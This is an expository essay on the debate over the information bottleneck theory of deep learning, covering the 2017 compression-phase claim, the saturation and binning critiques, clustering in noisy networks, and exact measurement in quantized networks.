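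Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the 2017 labels were deliberately noisy, though the input left only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about them. Amjad and Geiger see no conflict with the 2017 claims, because later layers could still compress more while predicting equally well. That seems right, so this caveat counts against a trade-off between layers but not against the compression phase.

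### How much information a sample can certify

Researchers can make I(X;T) finite and responsive to training by building noise into the network, but they still have to estimate it. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples cannot exceed a value of the order of ln N if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution.

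The argument is easiest to follow for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a known distribution p and an unknown one q, of which mutual information is a special case. If q is altered slightly so that each sample comes from p with probability 1/N, the divergence from p to the altered distribution is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the altered distribution contain no draw from p and are indistinguishable from samples from q. A lower bound that is valid for the altered distribution therefore cannot exceed ln N for q either, however large the true divergence is.

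Under this limit, certifying 20 nats (about 29 bits) takes at least e²⁰, or roughly 5 × 10⁸, samples. But the limit applies to an unusual setting, in which the joint distribution is known and only the separate distributions have to be sampled. For ordinary samples of input and representation together, the theorem gives a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats. Certifying 20 nats then takes at least about 1,800 samples, though that many may not be enough. The number of samples required still grows exponentially with the information to be certified. A prompt of 20 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary has about 216 nats of entropy, and certifying that much would take more than 10⁴⁵ samples, so it has to be established by the injectivity proof rather than by sampling.

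The limit applies only to guarantees that hold without assumptions about the distribution. An estimator that relies on known properties of the noise can do better. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose one that often gives realistic values but guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### The case for a coarse measure

Defenders of the information plane can accept this objection and still find the binned values useful. A binned entropy of 3 bits means that the inputs occupy the equivalent of eight equally full cells, so the representation is simple at that resolution. If the value falls from 10 bits to 3 during training, the layer's representation has changed even though I(X;T) stayed the same. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, who call the exact quantity vacuous, also write that the binned one "encodes nontrivial information about the feature maps". Geiger considers the information plane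 a valid summary of a layer's geometry, with two numbers per epoch, provided that readers take the estimator into account.

Coarse measurement can even be an advantage. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks that sort four equally likely groups of inputs into two classes. One network's output places the classes on opposite sides of 0.5, and the other's interleaves them. Both outputs have the same exact mutual information with the label, since each determines the class. If the outputs are split into two bins at 0.5, the first still has 1 bit of information about the label and the second has none. They therefore suggest replacing I(X;T) with a binned or noisy version when training networks. They add that the bins should follow the scale of the activations, because otherwise a network could lower the measured value just by shrinking all its activations.

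This defence gives up part of the original theory. The 2015 argument for compression relied on a guarantee that tightens as I(X;T) falls. With the exact 12 bits and the largest training set, the guarantee sets a limit of about 139 bits in every layer, ignoring the constant factor, and training never improves it. The binned value gives a smaller limit, but for a classifier that reads binned activations, and the actual network reads unbinned ones. To apply the guarantee to the actual network, one would have to show that it predicts about as well when its activations are rounded to the same 30 bins.

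## The objection that the compression came from the activation function and the bins

Even if the binned value is a valid description of a layer, its fall in the 2017 experiment needs an explanation. Saxe and colleagues attributed it to saturation. As the weights grew during training, more activations moved to the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they landed in the outermost bins. If this explanation is right, the compression should disappear with an activation function that lacks one of the flat ends, or with different bins.

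### Replacing tanh with ReLU

The critics started from code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had supplied and repeated the original experiment, with tanh layers, 30 bins and random batches of 256 examples. They reproduced both phases of the 2017 result, so the disagreement was about its cause.

The critics then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. ReLU has no upper limit, so it has no obvious range to divide into bins. They trained the network to the end, found the largest activation of any neuron at any epoch, and used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest values. Measured this way, each ReLU layer's information about the input rose throughout training. Only the output layer compressed, and its two neurons were sigmoids, which flatten at both ends. Both the tanh and the ReLU network did well on test data.

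Histograms of the activations fit the saturation explanation. In the tanh network, the activations of the last three layers ended up in the top and bottom bins. In the ReLU network, the share of activations at zero stayed about the same, while the positive ones spread over an increasingly wide range.

To rule out an accident of the small task, Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST. These had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, and 10 outputs. Instead of bins, they assumed Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 0.1 on every activation and used a kernel density estimator. This method places a Gaussian cloud around the activation vector hᵢ of each of P test images. The information about the input is then at most

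−(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ].

The result is log₂ P if all the vectors are many standard deviations apart, because only the term with j = i counts, and zero if they all coincide. A similar formula with 4σ² in place of σ² gives a lower bound, so the value for the assumed noise lies between the two bounds.

The tanh layers again compressed, and the ReLU layers did not. This check was limited to one training run per network, because it took a lot of computation, and to networks with three small hidden layers, because the estimator is less accurate for large ones.

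On the 2017 task, where they could average over 50 runs, the same estimator showed compression with tanh, though less than the bins had shown, and none with ReLU. They also tried softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which flattens on both sides but more gradually than tanh, and found modest compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smoothed ReLU, produced none. One would expect these differences if saturation causes the compression.

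The last check used a nearest-neighbour estimator to infer entropy from the distance between each activation vector and its second-closest neighbour. If the assumed noise always has the same size, the entropy of the representation and its information about the input differ only by a constant, so they rise and fall together. Over 50 runs, entropy fell during training in several tanh layers but not in the ReLU layers.

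These checks are less independent than they look, because estimates based on fixed-width bins, fixed-variance noise and distances between neighbours all depend on the overall size of the activations. If every activation in a layer doubles, the nearest-neighbour estimate rises by one bit per neuron, even though the inputs keep the same relative positions. ReLU activations tend to grow as the weights grow, so the rising curves may partly reflect that growth.

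### A network of three neurons

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference between tanh and ReLU with a network small enough to calculate exactly. It has one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The input X follows a standard normal distribution, and the hidden activation is h = f(wX), where w is the weight and f the activation function. Sorting h into bins gives T. Since X determines T,

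I(T;X) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that h falls into bin i.

For tanh, each bin corresponds to one interval of inputs. If the bin runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, then

pᵢ = Φ(artanh(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(artanh(bᵢ)/w),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and artanh is the inverse of tanh. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, each bin is 1/15 wide and the top one starts at 14/15. The activation reaches 14/15 when wX is about 1.68. For w = 1, an input must therefore exceed 1.68 to land in the top bin, and fewer than 5 percent do. For w = 10, it only has to exceed 0.168, and 43 percent do.

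The following table gives the results for four weights. The ReLU bins are also 1/15 wide, starting from zero.

| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost tanh bins | Information with tanh (bits) | Information with ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At w = 0.1, the neuron operates on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, and 99.9 percent of the inputs fall into the ten bins around zero. Increasing the weight spreads them out until, at w = 1, they cover all 30 bins fairly evenly and the information is just short of its maximum, log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. With larger weights, the inputs pile up in the bins at the two ends. In the limit, T indicates only whether X is positive or negative, which is 1 bit.

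A tanh network that starts with small weights can hardly avoid this sequence. At first, the whole network computes a nearly linear function of its input. To learn anything more complicated, it needs weights large enough to reach the curved parts of the tanh function. The weights did grow in all the networks that the critics trained. Saturation could also explain the slow progress during the compression phase, which the 2017 account attributed to diffusion. Where the curve is flat, a change in the weights hardly changes the activation, so the gradients are small.

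With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always lands in the bin that contains zero. The positive half spreads over a range proportional to w. If the bins have a fixed width δ much smaller than w, the information is approximately

1.5 + ½ log₂(w/δ)

bits. Each doubling of the weight adds half a bit, and there is no upper limit.

This increase occurs only because the bins have a fixed width. For a positive weight, max(0, wX) equals w times max(0, X), so if the bins widened in proportion to w, every input would stay in the same bin and the information would not change. The bins therefore produce the rise in the ReLU column, just as they produce the fall in the tanh column. The exact information between X and h is infinite in every row of the table, for both functions.

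The model has only one hidden neuron, so it can't show other ways a layer might compress. Several neurons could become so correlated that together they carry little more information than one of them alone, or a layer could stop responding to irrelevant directions of the input. Saxe and colleagues looked for such effects in linear networks and found no overall compression.

### The assumed noise and the accuracy of the estimate

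The bin probabilities in the three-neuron model are exact, and with tanh the mutual information still rises and then falls, so a better estimator would not remove the effect.

The critics changed only the bins to show how much the result depends on them. They spaced the bin edges evenly from −50 to 50 along the weighted sum that enters the neuron, then passed the edges through tanh. This packed the bins tightly near −1 and 1, where the original bins were too coarse to separate saturated activations. With the new bins, the information in the three-neuron model kept rising as the weight grew, and most layers of the 2017 tanh network, trained as before, no longer showed compression.

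With bins as fine as the computer's own number format, most layers of the tanh network stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers, near the output, lost information to rounding, and only close to the end of training.

The original bins can be partly defended. The next layer receives the activation, not the weighted sum, and tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ by less than four billionths. The next layer would need enormous weights to use such a difference, so a measure that ignores it may better describe what the network can use than one that counts it. But this argument doesn't justify a bin width of 1/15 in particular, or establish a link to generalization. Saxe and colleagues consider it unclear whether resistance to noise that is absent from the networks affects how well they generalize.

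Their example of linear networks makes the difficulty concrete. Let a network compute w₂w₁X, with the hidden activation h = w₁X. Dividing the first weight by c and multiplying the second by c leaves the output the same for every input, so all the networks in this family generalize equally well. If the analyst now assumes Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the hidden activation, the measured information is

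I(T;X) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁² / (c²σ²)).

The published formula omits the factor ½, but this doesn't affect the argument. With σ = 1, a network with weights 10 and 0.1 has 3.3 bits of information about its input, and a network with weights 0.1 and 10 has 0.007 bits, although both output X.

A low value therefore cannot by itself explain good generalization. The example also weakens a main attraction of the information plane, that it seemed to put different networks on a common scale. The same exchange of weights is possible in ReLU networks, as long as c is positive. A defender could reply that training doesn't pick c arbitrarily, and that a change within one training run may be meaningful even if a comparison between networks is not. To show this, they would have to separate changes in the size of the activations from changes in their arrangement.

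### The reply in the review thread and the thesis

In late 2017 the paper was under review for ICLR, a machine learning conference that reviews submissions publicly on the website OpenReview. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied there with a post titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" and wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". They gave an example of a ReLU network that did go through both phases. The critics responded with the kernel density and nearest-neighbour checks, and again found no compression with ReLU.

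Over the following two years, Saxe and colleagues strengthened their criticism of the information bottleneck theory of deep learning but became more cautious about ReLU. In November 2017, they wrote that their results "complicate" the theory. In the 2018 conference version, they wrote that the results "put in doubt the generality" of the theory as an explanation of generalization. They also wrote in that version's introduction that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase". In the 2019 journal version, they added "under standard training procedures", and in the discussion they said only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress".

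Shwartz-Ziv answered more fully in his thesis. Tanh activations lie between −1 and 1, so one set of bins covers them. For functions without an upper limit, he argues, the bins or the noise must be adapted to each layer at each stage of training. The critics had used one range for all layers and epochs, and their kernel density estimator had used one noise level throughout. He concludes that the critics' estimates mix unrelated factors because activations vary so much in size.

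Suppose the largest activation during training is 50, so each of the 100 bins is 0.5 wide. A layer whose activations lie between 0 and 1 early in training spans only two bins per neuron. If its activations later spread to between 0 and 20, the layer spans 40 bins per neuron, and its measured information can rise even if it has begun to merge some of its inputs.

The thesis also collects reports of compression in ReLU networks from other groups, and these vary in strength. Nash and colleagues saw it in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and Darlow and Storkey saw it in a much larger image classifier. Both groups trained a second network to generate images from a layer's activations and used its success to compute a lower bound on the information. That bound can fall because the second network does worse, even if the layer has lost no information. Elad and colleagues, using another estimator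 on MNIST, found compression only when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* reports compression with ReLU and even with linear activations, but in networks with built-in noise.

Shwartz-Ziv's own result for ResNet-32, a falling upper limit, is not direct evidence of compression either.

### Which parts of the objection the reply meets

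The reply's example of a ReLU network that compresses refutes the claim that ReLU networks never do, at least for the measure used there. The more cautious wording of 2019 is compatible with this result. Double-sided saturation is then not the only way to produce measured compression.

The complaint about a single range also has merit. In the 2019 version, Saxe and colleagues defend their procedure on the grounds that it gives the same result as infinitely many bins of equal width, so it places no limit on how large the activations can become. That is correct, but it doesn't address the problem of scale. Fixed-width bins make the measured information of a ReLU neuron rise with its weight, so the rising ReLU curves are weak evidence that these layers retained more and more information about their inputs.

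The reply gives much less support to the 2017 result. Compression in other networks doesn't show that something other than saturation caused the original tanh curves. The histograms, the weaker effect with softsign, and the fact that most of the compression disappears under different bins all still point to saturation. Neither the thesis nor Lorenzen and colleagues' account of the review thread contains an answer to this evidence.

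Scale also affects the tanh measurements, even though tanh has a bounded range. In the three-neuron model with w = 0.1, the activations occupy only a third of the bins. As w increases to 1, the measured information rises from 2.6 to 4.9 bits, mostly because the activations spread across more bins, which also raises the ReLU values. If a fixed bin width makes the ReLU measurements unreliable, it also casts doubt on early increases in a tanh layer's measured information about the input.

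The critics could have estimated mutual information incorrectly only if there was a correct finite value that they missed. For the 2017 tanh network, the exact value was a constant 12 bits, apart from rounding. Bins that follow the size of the activations may well be more sensible than fixed ones, especially for ReLU, but they are still a convention. If changing the bins makes compression appear, that supports the critics' point that the assumed noise matters.

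## The view that compression is clustering of representations

The exact mutual information in the 2017 tanh network stayed at 12 bits, but the binned value fell in repeated runs, including the critics' own, so something in the layers was changing. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Ziv Goldfeld and six colleagues identified the change as clustering, in which the representations of inputs from the same class moved together until the bins could no longer separate them. On this view, the 2017 experiment detected a real change in the network, but the change was wrongly described as a loss of mutual information. Clusters can form through saturation, but also in other ways.

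### Noise inside the network

To test this idea, the team needed a form of I(X;T) that was finite and could change as the network learned. They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden neuron, so that layer ℓ computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the ordinary layer and Z_ℓ is the noise. The next layer receives the noisy activations, and the network trains with them. If two inputs produce activations much less than σ apart, the next layer can hardly tell them apart either. I(X;T) then depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality.

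Results from noisy networks are relevant to ordinary ones only if the noise changes little. Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, with eight random starts at each noise level. The average number of errors on 10,000 validation images was 50 without noise, 50 at σ = 0.05, 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 at σ = 0.5. With small noise, the networks also learned representations similar to those of the noiseless network, although less so in the middle layers. The team switched the noise off for these tests, so the error counts show that training with a little noise does little harm, but they don't measure how well the networks classify while the noise is on.

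The estimator uses the fact that the distribution of the noise is known. It starts from

I(X;T) = h(T) − average of h(T|X = x),

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. For the first term, one runs many inputs through the network and records the layer's activations just before its own noise is added. A Gaussian cloud of width σ around each recorded point gives an approximate distribution for T. For the second term, one runs a single input many times. The noise in earlier layers shifts the recorded point from run to run, and the same construction gives the distribution of T for that input. Neither entropy has a simple formula, so the last step draws random points from each distribution and averages the negative logarithm of its density there.

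### One neuron and four inputs

The link between clustering and information is easiest to see in a single neuron with added noise Z, T = tanh(wX + b) + Z. Goldfeld and colleagues gave it four equally likely inputs: −3, −1 and 1 in one class, and 3 in the other. They set the noise level σ to 0.01. The neuron learned a bias of about −2.3w, which puts the steep part of the tanh curve between 1 and 3. This bias gives the following activations before noise.

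| Weight w | Input −3 | Input −1 | Input 1 | Input 3 | Distinguishable groups | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.990 | −0.929 | −0.572 | 0.336 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.999 | 0.970 | 2 | 0.8 |

Training starts at w = 0, where all four inputs give the same activation. As the weight grows, the activations spread out until the noise no longer hides which input produced them, and the information approaches 2 bits. Then −3 and −1 both reach the flat end of the curve, and their activations merge. Half of the time, an observer of T now can't tell which of two equally likely inputs occurred. This uncertainty is 1 bit, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. When input 1 joins them, the observer can't distinguish between three inputs three-quarters of the time, and the information drops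 to 0.81 bits. In the training run, the two mergers appeared as dips in the information at around epochs 1,000 and 10,000.

The final value of 0.81 bits is also the entropy of the label. The neuron's output now contains the information needed to identify the class and almost nothing else, as the bottleneck theory predicts. But the only change was that three points moved to within a hundredth of each other.

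With more noise, the measured value no longer falls. At any weight, the activations for −3 and −1 differ by at most about 0.21, and those for −1 and 1 by at most about 0.39. If σ is 0.5, the noise blurs the three inputs together from the start, so their merging removes almost no information. The measured value only rises as the two classes separate.

A second example shows that clustering does not require a flat activation function. It uses leaky ReLU, max(x, x/10), which has no flat part and can be inverted. Two such neurons in a row learned to output 0 for the inputs 1 to 4 and ¼ for the inputs 5 to 8. The first neuron acquired a negative weight, and its bias placed the inputs 5 to 8 on the shallow side of the function, which shrinks distances tenfold compared with the other side. The representations of these inputs first moved apart and then came too close together to distinguish through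 the noise, so the information rose and then fell. This refutes the claim that only saturating functions can compress. But the example uses starting weights chosen to make the effect visible, so it does not show how often the effect occurs in practice.

### The 2017 network with noise

Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise to the 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network and trained it on the original task.

| Activation function | σ | Weights kept near orthonormal | Test accuracy | Fall in information |
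|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.005 | no | 97% | clear |
| tanh | 0.005 | yes | 98% | none after early fluctuations |
| tanh | 0.01 | no | 97% | very mild |
| ReLU | 0.01 | no | 96% | almost none |
| linear | 0.01 | no | 89% | clear |

In the first run, the last hidden layer has three neurons, so each input can be drawn as a point in a cube. The information rose until epoch 28, when the points began to move away from each other along a curve. Around epoch 80, the points began to gather and the information fell. Later, saturation pushed the points into opposite corners of the cube, and the information fell further. From the third layer on, distances between inputs of the same class became much smaller than distances between inputs of different classes.

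For the second run, the team followed every training step with the correction

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.00005. This nudges the sets of weights leading into different neurons towards length 1 and towards right angles with each other. Most neurons then stayed out of saturation, no tight clusters formed, and the long fall in information was gone. Because the team intervened on the weights instead of only watching them, this is stronger evidence than a match between two curves. It does not separate the effect of clustering from that of saturation, since the correction suppressed both. The network without compression was also slightly more accurate, which is awkward for the claim that compression produces generalization.

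The linear network cannot saturate. Its information fell because several clusters formed and because each layer projects its input onto fewer dimensions, which can bring distant points together. For example, a neuron that adds the coordinates of its input maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. In the ReLU network, many activations gathered at zero while others kept growing without limit, and the two effects on the information roughly cancelled out.

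The tanh run with σ = 0.01 is a problem for the method because the neurons still saturated and the points still clustered, but the information hardly fell. Goldfeld and colleagues explain in their appendix that larger noise already blurs the points of one class together before they gather, so the two phenomena "decouple". This qualifies the statement in their main text that changes in the information always track clustering. Doubling the noise was enough to cause the decoupling here, and test accuracy was still 97 percent. A missing compression phase is therefore no evidence that clusters are missing. The choice of σ can decide whether compression appears, much as the choice of bins did in the earlier experiments, although each σ here belongs to a network that actually runs with that noise.

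### Binned entropy as a measure of clustering

Ordinary networks have no such noise, but their binned entropy also falls when points cluster, because the points then occupy fewer bins. In the noisy versions of the 2017 network, the team computed both the mutual information and the binned entropy, using bins 10σ wide for the latter. The two quantities had different values but rose and fell together. The team concluded that the earlier studies of deterministic networks had been measuring clustering, at a resolution set by the bin width.

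Geiger is more cautious than Goldfeld's team, who call clustering the phenomenon of interest. Binned entropy also falls if a layer's activations all shrink towards a single point, whether or not they form separate groups. He therefore speaks of geometric compression, which covers both shrinking and clustering, and says only that it is consistent with the compression seen with many estimators. Shrinking is unlikely to explain the 2017 result, because those activations moved outwards to −1 and 1. It is a more likely explanation when a penalty on large weights produces the compression.

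Binned entropy also does not depend on the labels. Two cells that each hold half of the inputs give 1 bit whether they match the two classes or mix them completely. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore had to compare distances between inputs of the same class with distances between inputs of different classes to find out whether clusters followed the classes.

In wide layers, binned entropy misses clustering. The team's convolutional network for MNIST has a layer of 128 tanh neurons and was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations, instead of Gaussian noise. The network's binned entropy stayed near its maximum even with two bins per neuron, one for negative activations and one for positive. With these bins, two of the 10,000 images share a cell only if their activations have the same sign on all 128 neurons. Suppose that images of the same digit agree in sign on each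 neuron with probability 0.9, independently of the other neurons. The chance that they agree on all 128 is then about 1.4 in a million, so only about seven of the roughly five million same-digit pairs would share a cell.

The images still clustered. After one epoch, same-class distances had separated from between-class distances in both fully connected layers, but they separated little in the two convolutional layers. The binned entropy of single neurons in the 128-neuron layer also fell gradually, by an average of at least 0.002 nats per epoch, or about a quarter of a nat over the whole run. A flat curve for an entire wide layer is therefore weak evidence of whether its representations have clustered.

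### The cost of the estimate

Estimating the mutual information of a noisy network takes a lot of computation, even when the network is tiny. The estimator's error bound scales as cᵈ/√n, where d is the number of neurons in the layer, n is the number of samples and c is a constant. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples, and each extra neuron multiplies the required number by c². For the 2017 network, an error of about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the plot's vertical scale, required 4 × 10⁹ samples. That was more than Goldfeld and colleagues could compute, so they used 4 × 10⁶, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

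That check is reasonable, because the bound covers the worst possible distribution and real layers may be much easier, but it is not a guarantee. The team warns in its appendix that consistent estimates can still be biased and that no empirical test can rule this out. It also gives a worst-case minimum of about 2^(0.99d) samples to avoid bias when σ is around 0.1, which is roughly 10³⁸ samples for the 128-neuron layer. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, no good estimator can avoid this exponential growth.

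One way around the problem is to shrink the data first. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) reduced each MNIST image to four numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a short code. They also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers, using the directions in which the activations varied most, and estimated the information between the two summaries. Their convolutional network used leaky ReLU and had a little noise after each layer. They found no clear large-scale compression phase, though there may have been several smaller ones, whose number seemed to differ between layers. These estimates depend on what the summaries preserve. Butakov and colleagues prove that a summary can be the best possible for linear reconstruction and still lose all the information that the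 data share with another variable.

Sliced mutual information, a substitute that Goldfeld later helped to propose, takes less computation and averages the mutual information over random one-dimensional projections of both variables. It has a different weakness, which *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows using two Gaussian vectors with d coordinates each, where each coordinate of one has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of the other. Their mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²) nats, which grows with d and becomes infinite as ρ approaches 1, but the sliced value never exceeds 3/(d − 1) nats, or about 0.024 nats for 128 coordinates. Replacing every coordinate with a copy of the first lowers the mutual information but raises the sliced value. A layer whose neurons all repeat one signal could therefore appear to have gained information.

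### What the word "information" adds

In a noisy network, clustering can reasonably be described as a loss of information. Once noise has hidden the difference between two inputs, no later layer can recover that difference from the activations it receives. The number of bits is also easy to interpret, since it is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that can still be told apart. Built-in noise answers the critics' example of linear networks that differ only in how they divide a factor between two weights. With noise between the two weights, the network with larger hidden activations is less affected by the noise, so the difference in measured information reflects a difference in how the networks behave.

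An ordinary network has no noise to blur the differences between nearby activations, and a later layer with large enough weights can pull a tight cluster apart again. The binned curves for such a network reflect distances between activations relative to a chosen scale. Histograms of distances show this more directly, distinguish between classes, and worked in the wide layer where binned entropy failed. Goldfeld and colleagues come close to giving up mutual information as a measure. They write that even in noisy networks it "merely tracks the same clustering effect", and they recommend studying the clusters. Giving it up would lose its original attraction, which is that it does not depend on the scale or form of the activations.

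A more recent result makes the connection between the two descriptions exact enough to be useful. It concerns neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the representations of each class's training examples contract towards a single point. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, divide a layer's activations by their greatest possible length and add noise with standard deviation σ to obtain Z. They then prove that

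I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) ≤ V / 2σ²,

where V is the average squared distance of the rescaled activations from their class mean. The left side is the surplus, the information about the input that says nothing about the label. If V is 0.04 and σ is 0.1, the surplus is at most 2 nats, and if V shrinks to 0.0004, it is at most 0.02 nats. The rescaling means that the limit cannot fall just because all the activations have shrunk. With σ = 0.01, however, the first limit would be 200 nats, far more than the 9.2 nats needed to identify one of 10,000 images. Until the clusters are tight compared with the noise, the theorem says nothing useful about the surplus.

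Sakamoto and Sato also offer a reason why the contraction may come late. For certain networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ and step size η, they prove that the training loss is low after a time proportional to 1/η and the clusters are tight after a time proportional to 1/(λη). With λ = 0.01, the second time is about a hundred times the first, apart from logarithmic factors. Both times are upper bounds, so the theorem does not rule out earlier clustering. In their MNIST experiments with ReLU networks, stronger weight decay made both the within-class variance and the estimated surplus fall sooner. Some of the estimates were negative, which mutual information cannot be, so they are better evidence for the trend than for the amounts. The noise in this theorem is again present only in the analysis, and the inequality that converts distances into bits depends on the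 choice of σ.

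## Whether compression appears when information is measured exactly or with adaptive methods

From 2018 on, several groups tried to settle the dispute with better measurements of information. Some adapted the bins or the noise to the activations, some built a more accurate estimator, and one changed the network so that its information could be computed exactly. They found compression in some networks but not in others, and the dispute continued.

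### Bins that follow the activations

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the complaint that one range of bins does not suit a whole ReLU network. They found that the largest activations could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so a single range could put all the activations of some layers into the lowest bin.

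Their method sets new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. Each input then becomes a list of bin numbers, one per neuron, and the entropy of these lists is the measured information.

In the earlier three-neuron model, the tanh neuron with 30 such bins has 4.9 bits of information about its input at every weight, because each bin always receives a thirtieth of the inputs. The ReLU neuron has about 3.3 bits at every positive weight. The value therefore no longer falls with tanh or rises with ReLU, as it did with fixed bins. In a single neuron, only ties can now lower the value, for example when a tanh neuron saturates so deeply that rounding makes its activations equal. In a layer with several neurons, the value can also fall because the neurons start to repeat each other.

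Chelombiev and colleagues trained the small network from the 2017 experiment on the same task, using 50 random sets of starting weights for each activation function. With ReLU, the outcome depended on the starting weights. In some runs the hidden layers compressed first and fitted afterwards, the reverse of the 2017 order. In others they only fitted, or their information hardly changed. Chelombiev and colleagues show examples of these patterns but don't report how often each occurred. The rises and falls mostly cancelled out when averaged over the 50 runs.

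Tanh compressed most strongly. ELU, Swish and centred softplus, which are smooth relatives of ReLU and do not flatten at both ends, also compressed on average. Ordinary softplus behaved differently from the centred version, although the two curves differ only in height. Equal-count bins move with the activations, so a shift in height does not affect the measurement, and the difference probably arose in training.

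Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the clearest effect. With it, the ReLU networks compressed late in training, and the compression was strong even in the average over 50 runs. Larger penalties drew all the layers towards one point on the information plane. Geiger suggests that weight decay makes many ReLU neurons inactive. If so, some of the information loss may be real, since a neuron that outputs zero for two inputs no longer distinguishes them. Shrinking activations alone cannot explain the compression, because equal-count bins shrink along with them.

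Geiger also finds these results particularly hard to interpret. The bins are narrow where activations are dense and wide where they are sparse, so two nearly equal activations may fall in different bins while two distant ones share a bin. This can hide a tight cluster by splitting it across several bins.

As a check, Chelombiev and colleagues also adapted the kernel density estimator, setting the variance of the assumed noise for each layer and epoch to 0.001 times the largest activation. A ReLU network that had shown no hidden-layer compression with fixed noise then showed some. As published, this rule removes only part of the effect of activation scale. If all activations double, the squared distances between them quadruple but the noise variance only doubles, so the measured information can still rise. A variance proportional to the square of the largest activation would avoid this.

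### A faster and more accurate estimator

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, had meanwhile looked for the fault in the estimator. Theirs, called EDGE, works in four steps:

1. It shifts every coordinate of a data point by a random offset, divides it by a width ε and rounds down. Nearby points usually end up in the same cell.
2. A random function assigns the cells to numbered buckets. The number of buckets grows with the number of samples N, not with the number of possible cells, which would be enormous in a wide layer.
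3. After doing this for both variables, it counts how many samples fall into bucket i of the first (Nᵢ), bucket j of the second (Mⱼ) and both at once (Nᵢⱼ). The estimate is Σ (Nᵢⱼ/N) log(Nᵢⱼ N / NᵢMⱼ).
4. It repeats the calculation for several widths and combines the results with weights that cancel the largest errors. If the error were exactly proportional to ε, for instance, twice the estimate at width ε minus the estimate at width 2ε would be free of it.

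The computing time grows only in proportion to N, and for sufficiently smooth distributions the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Noshad and colleagues applied EDGE to the MNIST network in which the critics had found no compression with ReLU. They averaged 20 runs for each activation function and found some compression in every hidden layer with both ReLU and tanh, though in different amounts. A second fully connected ReLU network also compressed. They attributed the critics' different result to their kernel density method, whose upper bound was sometimes twice its lower bound.

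But the accuracy guarantee does not cover these networks. It requires a limit on how much more probable a pair of values can be than if the two variables were independent, and no such limit exists when a continuous input fixes the activations exactly. Apart from rounding, the exact information in a tanh layer cannot fall, so any fall in the estimate must come from the widths and the buckets. The same explanation is likely for ReLU. Geiger notes that binning plays a major role in EDGE too, so activations drawing together could explain the measured fall.

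### Networks that compute with 256 values

In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values. This made the information finite, so they could calculate it exactly instead of estimating it.

They used quantization-aware training, a technique developed to make networks small enough for devices such as phones, because rounding the activations of a finished network would have been just another way of binning. At each epoch, the procedure records the smallest and largest activation in a layer and spaces 2ᵏ values evenly across that range. It rounds every activation to one of these values before passing it to the next layer. Only the gradients keep full precision. With k = 8, each neuron has 256 possible values. If two inputs produce the same rounded values throughout a layer,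 they also produce the same values in every later layer.

The main experiment used the 2017 task and network, with either tanh or ReLU in the hidden layers and softmax, which turns activations into probabilities, in the output layer. Lorenzen and colleagues trained each version 50 times for 8,000 epochs. They computed the information over all 4,096 input patterns, so there was no sampling error. The quantized networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

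In both versions, the output layer first fitted and then compressed. With tanh, the last hidden layer did the same, although a small compression interrupted its fitting phase. The earlier tanh layers stayed almost constant, close to the maximum, so they had little room for the fitting that the paper's summary reports in every layer. With ReLU, the hidden layers fitted and showed little or no compression. The last of them gained a little information about the input after about epoch 1,800.

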